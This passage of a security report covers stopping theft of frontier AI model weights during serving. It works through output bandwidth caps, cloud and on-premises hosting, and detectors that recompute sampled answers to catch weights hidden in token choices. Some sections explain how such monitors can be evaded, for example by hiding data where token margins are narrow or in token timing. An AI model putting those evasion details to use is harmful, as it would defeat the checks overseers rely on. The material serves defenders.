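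For public access, SL3 limits how fast each customer account can use the model. At RAND's example rate of 100 tokens a second, one account would need 158 years to receive 2 TB, but 2,000 accounts would need only a month. SL3 does not cap total output across accounts. Instead, the company monitors for warning signs such as a jump in traffic, large amounts of unreadable output and unusually long connections.

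The SL4 cap covers every connection, and the company enforces it physically, for example with cables of limited bandwidth. Its effect depends on where the company draws the boundary. One cap around the whole fleet would limit it to about 800 tokens a second, or 4 per cent of a single copy's output. A separate cap around each copy would limit each one to about 800 tokens a second, but an attacker who controlled all 2,000 copies could still send 2 TB in under four days. RAND concedes that setting the threshold needs more research.

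For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for a hardware limit on the data leaving each Weight Enclave, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They leave each company to set the figure according to its model's size and the attackers it expects. They explicitly assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Where this is false, as in the example fleet, the company needs other controls.

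The draft advises companies to process output inside the boundary so that less has to cross it. They can strip out thinking tokens, which are the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or combine many results into one. A model inside could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for a weaker model outside to carry out.

Suppose four-fifths of the example fleet's tokens are thinking that customers never see. Keeping those tokens inside the boundary cuts the outgoing flow to 32 MB a second. Sending each remaining token as a number of about 2 bytes, then converting it to text outside the boundary, halves the flow to 16 MB a second. The fleet would still send 2 TB in a day and a half. Limiting output suits a company's own researchers much better, because they may need only a summary of what the model produced.

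RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it. Based on the arithmetic, the answer seems to depend on the system, because a research cluster can work under a tight cap on its total output but a public fleet can't.

### Host, copy, site or customer

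The three-and-a-half-hour figure assumes that the thief receives every answer the fleet sends. The company can prevent this by capping output at several points, most importantly at each copy of the model.

The two hosts in a pair need a fast network to exchange intermediate results and download shards, but that network needs no route out of the building. Only the answers have to leave the building, and one host in each pair can send them over a separate link capped at 80 KB a second. An engineer who uses break-glass access to open a shell for an hour could send out at most 288 MB over that link, or 0.014 per cent of the weights. Without the cap, the same engineer could send a whole shard in 13 minutes.

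The cap on outbound traffic has to sit outside the host, in a network switch or a separate device, because an administrator could disable a limit that runs on the host itself. Anyone who can change the switch's settings therefore belongs in Tier 0.

Ordinary cables are too fast to enforce this cap for one copy. The slowest common network speed, 10 megabits a second, is about 16 times what a copy needs, and 2 TB would pass through such a link in 18 days. Fifteen copies could share one link, though, and their answers would nearly fill it. These figures count only the text of the answers. Many services wrap each token in a message of 100 bytes or more when they stream an answer, so the gateway should add the wrapping after the text has crossed the capped link.

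Caps on copies do little to stop a release engineer who plants code on every host, because that code can use all 2,000 links at once. But the engineer still has to receive the data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, recommend a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which nothing leaves an inference server unless it answers a request. If the gateway enforces the rule, the engineer can receive data only through customer accounts they control.

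Brown and colleagues give a formula for how many days this would take:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model, and *c* is the fraction of it left after compression. *E* is the data each account receives in a day, *s* is the share of that data that can carry hidden weights, and *N* is the number of accounts the thief uses. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any day, the chance that a theft taking *T* days succeeds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

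If an ordinary user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 27 KB, and a tenth of that data carries weights, a thief with 10,000 accounts would need about a century to receive a 1 TB copy. If each account also receives half an hour of speech a day at 64 kilobits a second, the time falls to 69 days. With a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, the thief would then succeed about half the time. Limiting the volume of output therefore protects weights much less well in a service that sends sound, images or video, and the company should cap each kind of output separately.

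| Where the cap sits | Limit in the example fleet | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No route out, except for the host that sends the pair's answers | Bulk copying from the other host | Data passed through the partner host |
| Copy | 80 KB/s | Bulk copying by someone who controls a few pairs | Slow copying from many pairs at once |
| Customer | 100 tokens/s per account | Theft through a few accounts | Theft through thousands of accounts |
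| Site | The normal total of the site's answers | Bulk copying over a route that the other caps missed | Anything hidden in the answers |

A site cap is still a useful backstop. All the fleet's answers total 1.3 gigabits a second, which two ordinary office network cables could carry. Data centres usually have far faster connections, and a company that buys only the capacity its answers need removes the excess a thief would use.

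### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth as part of a set of more than 100 security controls. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold the weights. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic.

Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights before someone noticed. The limits were evidently not that low in 2025, so they probably worked mainly as an alarm. In its fuller report, Anthropic calls the control experimental and describes it as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. It also says that building the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

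Neither account gives the size of the limits or names who may raise them. The fuller report describes extra reviews for some changes to security code and lists remaining work, starting with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to the company's controls. Until that work is finished, an outsider can't judge how much protection the limits give, because the whole model could leave through one exempt route.

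### Recomputing a sample of answers

With copies and customers capped, a thief's main remaining route is to hide weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. At many points in a sentence, several words would work equally well as the next one. Malicious serving software could choose "big" to signal a 0 and "large" to signal a 1, and an accomplice with a customer account could read off the data.

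The scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose relies on the way a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software then chooses one using random numbers. If those numbers all come from one starting value, called a seed, then the same model, request and seed should give nearly the same answer every time. The check works like this:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs each request and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
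2. A separate verification server picks a random sample from the log.
3. It runs each request and its answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores any token that differs, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

Honest hosts also produce some differences. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result and, when two tokens are nearly tied, change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token undetermined at about 2 per cent of positions. They therefore estimate how likely an honest host would be to produce each token. They call an unlikely token "suspicious" if it is among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if it is not.

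They then calculated the most information a thief could hide in tokens that pass the check. For a model with 30 billion weights, this was less than 0.5 per cent of what a thief could send without the check, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In the example fleet, a thief who receives 1 per cent of all answers would need about 289 days to get 200 GB. Getting 2 TB would take eight years instead of 14 days, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

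The check takes little compute because the verification server already has the finished answer and can process it in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating it. Rechecking 1 per cent of the example fleet's answers would take the capacity of at most 20 copies, and probably fewer than ten. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of only 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

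The result depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server is honest and doesn't leak weights itself. It holds a full copy of the model, so it belongs in Tier 0, and it should be able to send out only its verdicts.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the server checks.
- The thief can't choose the seeds. The company therefore has to remove any option that lets customers set one.
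- The thief has no other way to send signals, such as the timing of an answer.

The timing assumption is hard to meet, because a host could signal up to one bit per token by sending each token slightly early or late, without changing the text. The gateway should therefore release answers at a steady pace, as Rinberg and colleagues recommend.

The verification scheme also works well with enclaves. The verification server needs only the inputs and outputs, so it can catch malicious serving software that no outside monitor can inspect. If the service hides customers' text from its own staff, verification must run in an enclave too. The check also helps operations teams by finding faulty chips and software bugs.

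Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme detects hidden messages but does not prevent theft. A company could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but this would delay customers and require checking every answer. Otherwise, staff have to act on the warnings by slowing down an account or taking a host out of service.

### Too many false alarms

The original paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate per token. The abstract gives a rate below 0.01, or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. At the lower rate, checking every answer in the example fleet would flag 4,000 honest tokens a second, and checking 1 per cent of answers would flag 40.

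Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. They used four open models and resampled recorded answers into 1,000 streams of 250 answers each. The rule flagged nearly every honest stream. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief used only the model's top few choices, which count as suspicious rather than dangerous. The test is a little unfair to the earlier paper, which left each company to decide how to combine the scores, but it shows that the simplest way of using them doesn't work.

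Their replacement gathers evidence over many answers. Each time the software picks a token, the winner beats the runner-up by some margin. Rounding can easily reverse a narrow win but rarely a wide one, so the test looks for answers in which the host returned a different token despite a wide margin. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a stake that the test sets from earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 5 per cent and λ is 4. A mismatch multiplies the evidence by 4.8 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8, so the factor for honest answers averages 1 and the evidence has no tendency to grow. If half the answers contain a mismatch, the evidence passes 200 after about eight of them.

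The alarm sounds at 200, a level an honest stream has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching. Another 0.5 per cent covers the chance that *q* is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. The actual test averages seven such calculations, each with a different definition of a wide margin.

This test caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit the hidden data to places where the margin is narrow. The test caught some of these attacks, but on one model it missed all of them, including the fastest, which hid 0.03 bits per token. A faster attack might have escaped too.

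At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who received 1 per cent of the example fleet's answers would need about four years to collect 200 GB, which is slow enough to make bulk theft unattractive. A thief who received every answer, perhaps by taking over the gateway, would need only 15 days, so the caps on customers matter even when the check works well.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that small secrets are easier to leak than weights. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, the length of one long answer, so encrypted weights should stay behind the same outbound limits as unencrypted ones.

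The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while customers' requests and the serving software resemble those the company used to calibrate the test, so every major software release would need a new calibration. The models in both papers have at most 32 billion weights, far fewer than the example model. Rinberg and colleagues tested only ordinary token-by-token generation, while many services use a faster method in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. In some versions of that method, the large model accepts any sufficiently likely token, which would give a thief more room to hide data.

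### Signs that the limits are failing

The most common weakness is probably a route that somebody exempted from the transfer caps to get a job done. A single fast exempt route defeats the caps on all the others. Copying a new release to another site sends 2 TB out of the first one, so engineers will want an exemption for copying between storage systems. The encrypted disks that Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers would avoid this. Other likely exemptions include backups, the network for the baseboard controllers, and suppliers' remote-support connections.

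Logs and telemetry, the measurements that hosts report about themselves, can leak weights just as badly. If each host sends 1 KB a second, one host would need more than 30 years to send its shard, but all 4,000 hosts together would send 2 TB in under six days. A thief wouldn't need customer accounts to collect the data, so the company should count this traffic towards the cap on each host. At SL4, RAND recommends sending monitoring logs to a separate network through hardware that lets data travel only one way.

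Operators face the most pressure to raise a cap during an incident. If 500 copies fail, the other 1,500 each have to send a third more, and a tight cap will cut off answers and draw complaints from customers. An on-call engineer who can lift the cap will do so, and may forget to lower it again. The company can avoid this by setting the cap on each copy at perhaps one and a half times its normal traffic, or 120 KB a second. One copy could then send 2 TB in 193 days instead of 289, but that is a small loss of protection for removing the pressure to lift the cap. Raising the cap further should take two people from Tier 0, at least one of them from the security team, and the change should expire within hours.

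Three regular checks would show whether the limits still hold. The security team can compare the number of bytes that left each site with the number in the answers the gateway delivered, and investigate any difference. It can keep a list of exemptions, each with an owner and an end date, and track whether the list is growing. It can also try to send the marked random numbers from its insider tests over every outbound route that engineers use, including the emergency ones. The NIST control on which the SL5 draft builds requires tests of this kind but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. In the example fleet, a monthly test would be reasonable, with an extra one after any incident in which somebody raised a cap.

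## Fleets run by cloud providers, on customers' premises and in purpose-built sites

A company can impose access tiers, monthly tests and caps on outbound data only on machines it controls, and much frontier inference runs on machines that belong to someone else. Each new site that holds a copy of the model adds its technicians and administrators to the people the company must trust. For each site, the company needs to know who can access the host, who holds the keys to the weights, and what it can verify itself.

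### Frontier models on other companies' platforms

Exclusive partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies appear to be ending, according to InfoQ (2026). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, and customers can also get Claude through Google and Microsoft. Amazon (2026) announced a preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock in April 2026. On 8 September it added GPT-6 Astra, which AWS describes as OpenAI's most capable model to date (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

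The product's name is a poor guide to who runs the serving software. Documentation from AWS and Anthropic's *Availability by model provider*, and reports by Tech Wire Asia (2026) and InfoQ (2026), describe these arrangements:

| Service | Whose machines | Who runs the serving software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude or OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Machines that Anthropic manages, possibly outside AWS | Anthropic |
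| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Machines that Anthropic manages | Anthropic |

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Microsoft supplies the building and the accelerators on Azure, and Anthropic operates the inference. InfoQ reports that German businesses find OpenAI's models easier to approve because Microsoft runs them itself. The owner of the weights, however, should usually prefer to operate the inference itself. Anthropic's arrangement keeps Microsoft's staff out of the serving software, whereas a developer that hands its model to Bedrock depends on AWS for both the software and the building.

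Every extra platform adds people who can copy the weights. Suppose the example company, which has 18 such people, let two cloud companies run its model, and each of them also had 18. The total would be 54, well over RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people across all copies. Jang argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

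### AWS Nitro and access by the provider's staff

AWS addresses worries about its own staff with the Nitro System, which has underpinned its rented servers since 2017. On a typical cloud server, the provider's administrators have full access through the hypervisor. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, by AWS engineer Wilson (2026), describes three ways Nitro removes that access. Storage and networking are handled by cards physically separate from the processor that runs the customer's work. The hypervisor is small and has no shell or remote login. A security chip guards the firmware against unauthorised changes.

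AWS staff repairing a server can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, none of which returns customers' data, and the servers log every command. The example fleet's repair tool works the same way on a much smaller scale and has the same drawback. AWS admits that in rare cases its engineers can't debug a fault where it happens and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. The company accepts this and says it therefore has to test more thoroughly before release.

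Customers have several reasons, some stronger than others, to believe a cloud provider's promise that its staff can't access their content. One is that the promise can be part of the contract, as when AWS (2023) wrote into its service terms that its staff have no technical means to read or copy customers' content on Nitro servers. A customer can sue if the provider breaks the contract, which is useful for most data, but a lawsuit can't undo the leak of a model.

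AWS also hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the Nitro design in the last quarter of 2022 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC checked seven claims (Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*), including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customers' content, and that hosts run only signed software, which no employee can install directly. It found no gaps in the design. The review covered the architecture and the claims about it, and it took place years before AWS began to serve today's frontier models, so it is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about any particular host now.

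Wilson also describes a component that AWS added in 2026 to keep virtual machines apart, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that no unauthorised information passes between them. It gives strong protection against another customer on the same server, but doesn't help against an AWS developer who gets a bad update signed or a technician who fits an interposer.

Until September 2025, an AWS customer could lock its own administrators out of a rented machine but could not verify that a given machine was configured this way. AWS (2025) then introduced attestation for its servers, including those with AI chips. A model's owner can now rent machines from AWS, run its own serving software on them, and keep the keys in its own KMS elsewhere, which releases them only to machines that pass attestation. AWS would have the hardware but not the keys. However, AWS designs the hardware that signs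 the attestation, so the owner still has to trust AWS to report honestly on the machines it rents out.

### Bedrock and who can verify it

The owner of a model on Bedrock has less evidence of how its weights are protected. AWS runs many of the models there on a serving engine called Mantle. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the engine has no tools for interactive login, every software update must be signed, and the services that handle weights must attest to the software they run. These are the right controls, and AWS's security chief says in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle protects weights as well as privacy.

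Mantle runs in an account that belongs to AWS, and model providers have no access to it. The rule is meant to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from reading what customers type, and it does that well, but it also prevents them from inspecting the machines that hold their weights. AWS approves the software and runs the checks. Its public promises about staff access mostly cover customers' prompts and answers, so a developer's protection for its weights presumably depends on a private contract. That contract might include audits, and without them the developer would have to rely on AWS's assurances.

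A promise that operators can't access a serving engine doesn't prevent staff from reading what the engine passes on to another system. To use Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, for example, customers ordinarily have to choose a mode in which AWS keeps their prompts and outputs for human safety review, though some eligible customers can avoid this. This exception doesn't put weights at risk, but a weights owner should ask whether staff can read weights in backups, release storage and crash files.

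Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox have long let a customer approve or refuse requests from the provider's staff to access the customer's data. Staff can therefore still reach the data if a request is approved, whereas AWS says that Nitro has no way for its staff to do this. Google and Microsoft also rent out machines with enclaves, though the gaps in outside checking of their firmware described earlier apply here too. Much of Google's AI work, however, runs on its own TPU chips, which Jang says do not yet support enclaves.

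### Whether a cloud platform can meet SL3

Read literally, RAND's SL3 ban on third-party access to the weights rules out both Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, because another company's software reads the weights to answer each request.

A provider could argue that the rule is meant for outside monitoring and support services whose staff might see the weights, and that a platform with no staff access meets the rule's purpose. This argument has some merit, since a large cloud company may guard its buildings and sign its software more securely than a young AI company can. But the provider's developers can still change the software, and its key administrators may be able to change who gets the key. People in the same roles remain a risk when an AI company uses enclaves in its own fleet, but there the company at least chose them.

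The literal reading is therefore safer for Bedrock. Rented machines have a much better case when the owner of the weights runs the software and holds the keys, because the provider then has no readable copy of the weights. The same cloud company can fall on either side of the line depending on which product the developer uses.

Before handing over a model, the example company could ask the provider how many people can change the signed software on their own, who can edit the rules for the weights' key, and what limit applies to data leaving each copy. It could also ask to have its own testers try to extract marked random numbers from a host on the provider's platform. A provider that refuses all of this may still be secure, but the company couldn't verify that.

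Security also depends on who owns the building. Many data centres rent racks to several companies at once, an arrangement called colocation. Lawfare, a US publication on national security, points out that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same buildings, so an attacker might walk in and plant a device close to a rival's servers. An AI company that rents racks in such a building has its own administrators, but people from other companies use the same corridors.

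### Customers' own buildings

Some customers want the model on their own premises because their data is not allowed to leave the building or because they have no reliable connection. The promises that make a cloud provider acceptable mostly do not apply there.

AWS Outposts puts Nitro servers in a customer's building. Under its service terms (AWS, 2026), the customer is responsible for physical security, power and networking there, and any AWS commitment that depends on AWS controlling those things no longer applies. The customer must keep everyone except people designated by AWS away from the servers, unless AWS agrees otherwise in writing or there is an emergency such as a fire. The equipment may contain tamper monitoring. AWS can remove the servers if the customer breaks the terms, but by then someone may have copied what was on them.

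Google currently sells Gemini, a frontier model, to run on customers' premises, and relies on Blackwell's enclaves to protect the model from the customer. The enclaves have more to withstand there than in the example fleet, where the company can keep technicians and host administrators apart so that they don't defeat the enclave together. On a customer's premises, both work for the customer, which may itself want the weights. They would also have as long as they liked to fit an interposer, and the site's guards would work for the customer too.

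Splitting the model between hosts adds little protection on customers' premises. If the example company installed one pair of hosts at a customer's site, both halves would sit in one room under the same administrators. Ten such customers with 20 administrators each would add 200 people with access, more than the company's whole on-call rota, and the company couldn't screen any of them every six months as SL3 calls for.

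If a site has a connection, the model's owner can keep the keys. The owner can then refuse to release the next key if something looks wrong, though refusing a key doesn't affect a model that has already loaded. A disconnected site can't reach the key management service (KMS), so the key has to be stored on site with the weights, preferably inside the enclave.

Disconnected sites also patch slowly, even though they depend most on processor enclaves. Precision Federal, a contractor that installs models for US government agencies, describes sites that receive no automatic updates and send out no measurements. Staff there choose the model, serving software and hardware once and keep them for months. If researchers published an attack on the enclave during that time, the site might stay vulnerable until the next planned update.

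The owner can't verify much once such a site is running. It can attest the machines when it installs them, send its own technicians for repairs, and put a different hidden mark in each customer's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. These measures help to find a thief afterwards. To limit the loss beforehand, the owner can send only a distilled model and keep the large one on its own servers, which is probably the best choice for any customer it wouldn't trust with the large model's weights.

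Government agencies can use a model on hosts that a cloud provider runs. AWS (2026) has offered Claude Fable 5.1 this way since 1 September 2026 in GovCloud, a part of its cloud for the US government and regulated industries. Government services can also involve other companies. ConductAtlas, which summarises Anthropic's list of suppliers, says that Palantir's federal cloud service handles data for Claude for Government and no other Anthropic product. In a classified building that an agency runs itself, guards and cleared staff should make theft by a foreign state harder, but the agency's own administrators control the hosts.

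A site in another country is also exposed to that country's government, which might order a local operator to hand over a disk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. For a serving fleet, a reasonable starting point is to keep the strongest model's weights out of any country whose officials the company would not allow into the data center.

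### RAND's secure inference data centres

The company can remove most operators if the building is designed for the purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes secure inference data centres, which would only run trained models and are meant to reach SL5. RAND's 2024 report exempted production models from isolation at SL5, but RAND now thinks builders can start on such sites with proven technology. It recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the design has not yet been tested against SL5.

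The design relies on four restrictions:

- **Partitioning.** Engineers divide the system into separate parts, each with few functions. If the code that reads users' requests runs in a part of its own, an attacker who takes it over still has to get into the part that holds the weights. The parts exchange data under formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols behave as specified.
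- **One-way links.** A data diode is a device that physically carries data in one direction only, for example a fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Requests could enter through one diode and answers leave through another. An attacker outside couldn't then hold a live session with a host, and a filter on the outgoing link would see everything that left.
- **Fixed software.** The site runs a small set of purpose-built programs that stay the same between planned updates.
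- **Restricted physical access.** Few people enter, and few objects come in with them.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026), RAND's Steve Comer and his co-author Young reached similar choices by a different method. They started from the losses a data centre must prevent and worked out what each part of it may do, before considering particular attacks. They then removed every step the site could manage without. Their design has fixed software, no networking and minimal staff on site, and it accepts slow, intermittent service. They describe the data centre as a factory and conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose site has limited benefit. The SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves rest on a similar idea, but Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a developer's own research.

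### Maintaining an isolated site

A site like this has no on-call engineer who logs in to fix a failing host, so software would have to detect the failure through automatic tests, restart the host and, if that didn't work, move its share of the model to a spare. The failed host would stay switched off in its rack until the next visit.

Suppose such a site has 100 of the example company's hosts. At the fleet's failure rate, technicians would need to open about 22 of them a year, or about two a month. Monthly visits and four or five spare hosts would be enough in most months. Two people would do the work together, inspect the memory slots and destroy any faulty part instead of sending it back. Across the fleet's sites, technicians usually open more than two hosts a day, which would give an attacker far more chances.

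New software and models would arrive on encrypted disks during the same visits, after testing at a matching site that holds random numbers in place of the real weights. A known flaw might therefore remain for weeks or months. This is less dangerous than in an ordinary fleet because nobody can reach the machines over a network, but a hostile request could still exploit the flaw. A fault in every host would be worse, since the whole site might stop until someone arrived with a fix.

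### What service it could offer

The 100 hosts hold 50 copies of the model, which together can produce a million tokens a second. RAND's SL4 example for this model limits outbound data to 100 GB a year. Under that limit, the site could send only about 800 tokens a second, or roughly 100,000 answers of 500 words a day.

Such a site would have to keep nearly all its output inside, as reasoning or drafts. It would suit an analyst who submits thousands of documents and wants a ten-page assessment by the next morning. It would be little use for a public chatbot. It would also be poorly suited to agents that browse the web or operate other software, because each step needs a response from outside before the next can begin.

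RAND therefore recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access prevent more general use. National security is the clearest case because its users face the attackers SL5 is meant to stop and can often wait for an answer. RAND's design also protects the model and its answers from tampering, which matters to an agency that acts on those answers.

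A service that may be intermittent is less suited to emergency response. An emergency agency would probably need two sites, with visits on different dates, so that one fault couldn't leave it without a model during a crisis. Pilots are worthwhile because nobody can know how burdensome these restrictions are in practice until someone has worked under them.

### Comparing the sites

The levels in the table are judgements that assume the company and its partners carry out the measures described so far. A careless company could run any of these sites at SL1.

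| Kind of site | Operators with physical access | Operators with software access | Patching speed | Level plausibly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own fleet | Its own technicians, or the landlord's | Its release engineers, key administrators and four break-glass engineers | About a week | SL3, and SL4 with much more work |
| A provider's machines, with the company's software and keys | The provider's technicians | The company's release engineers, and the provider's developers for the layers underneath | About a week, if both act promptly | SL3 |
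| A provider's platform, such as Bedrock | The provider's technicians | The provider's developers and release staff | About a week, when the provider decides | SL2 if RAND's third-party rule applies literally; otherwise SL3 |
| A customer's premises, connected | The customer's staff | The customer's host administrators, and the company's release engineers | Days or weeks, when the customer agrees | SL2 for most customers |
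| A customer's premises, disconnected | The customer's staff | The customer's host administrators | Months | SL2 to SL4, depending on guards whom the company can't check |
| A purpose-built site | A few people on planned visits | Nobody while it runs; the developers beforehand | Weeks or months | SL4 for an early one, with SL5 as the aim |

Patching a fleet quickly makes it harder to limit the number of operators. An ordinary fleet has to patch quickly because so many people and programs can reach it, and this requires staff who can change the software on every host. A purpose-built site avoids both the fast patching and the staff it requires, which is sensible only if its designers made few mistakes.

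### The cost and capacity objection

Frontier companies have to find accelerators wherever they can, and customers want models inside the cloud they already use. A company that kept its weights off every partner's platform would lose both capacity and sales. Purpose-built sites would do even less to meet demand. Forty of them would hold as many hosts as the example fleet, but under the same output cap they could return only about 4 million long answers a day in total.

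Nobody seriously proposes serving the public from purpose-built sites. A 100-host site is equivalent to 2.5 per cent of the example fleet. Even if each host there cost three times as much to install and run as an ordinary one, the site would add 7.5 per cent to the fleet's cost. The threefold figure is invented, and the real one could be higher for a first attempt with custom parts. A government that wants SL5 for a few users might pay the extra cost itself.

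For the rest of the fleet, how a developer uses a partner's machines may matter more than whether it uses them. Running its own software and keeping its own keys there takes engineers' time but no extra accelerators. Anthropic already operates the software for Claude on Azure, so the arrangement is possible at scale. A developer can also choose which model to send to each site. In the earlier example, a small model answers nine requests in ten, so the large one runs on only 400 hosts. Those could all be in the developer's own buildings while partners serve the small model.

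Commercial pressure makes it harder for developers to keep their best public models off partners' infrastructure. Partners' customers want the strongest model on offer, and a developer that withheld it would lose business to one that didn't. OpenAI, for example, has put GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. Unreleased models are easier to keep on the developer's own infrastructure because no customer is waiting for them.

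IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, calls weights uniquely defensible because of their size. That advantage is easiest to use while a site is still being planned. Brookings warns that today's investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. A developer can write attestation, caps on outbound data and control of its own keys into the contract for an unbuilt site, but will find them much harder to get once its customers depend on the machines there.
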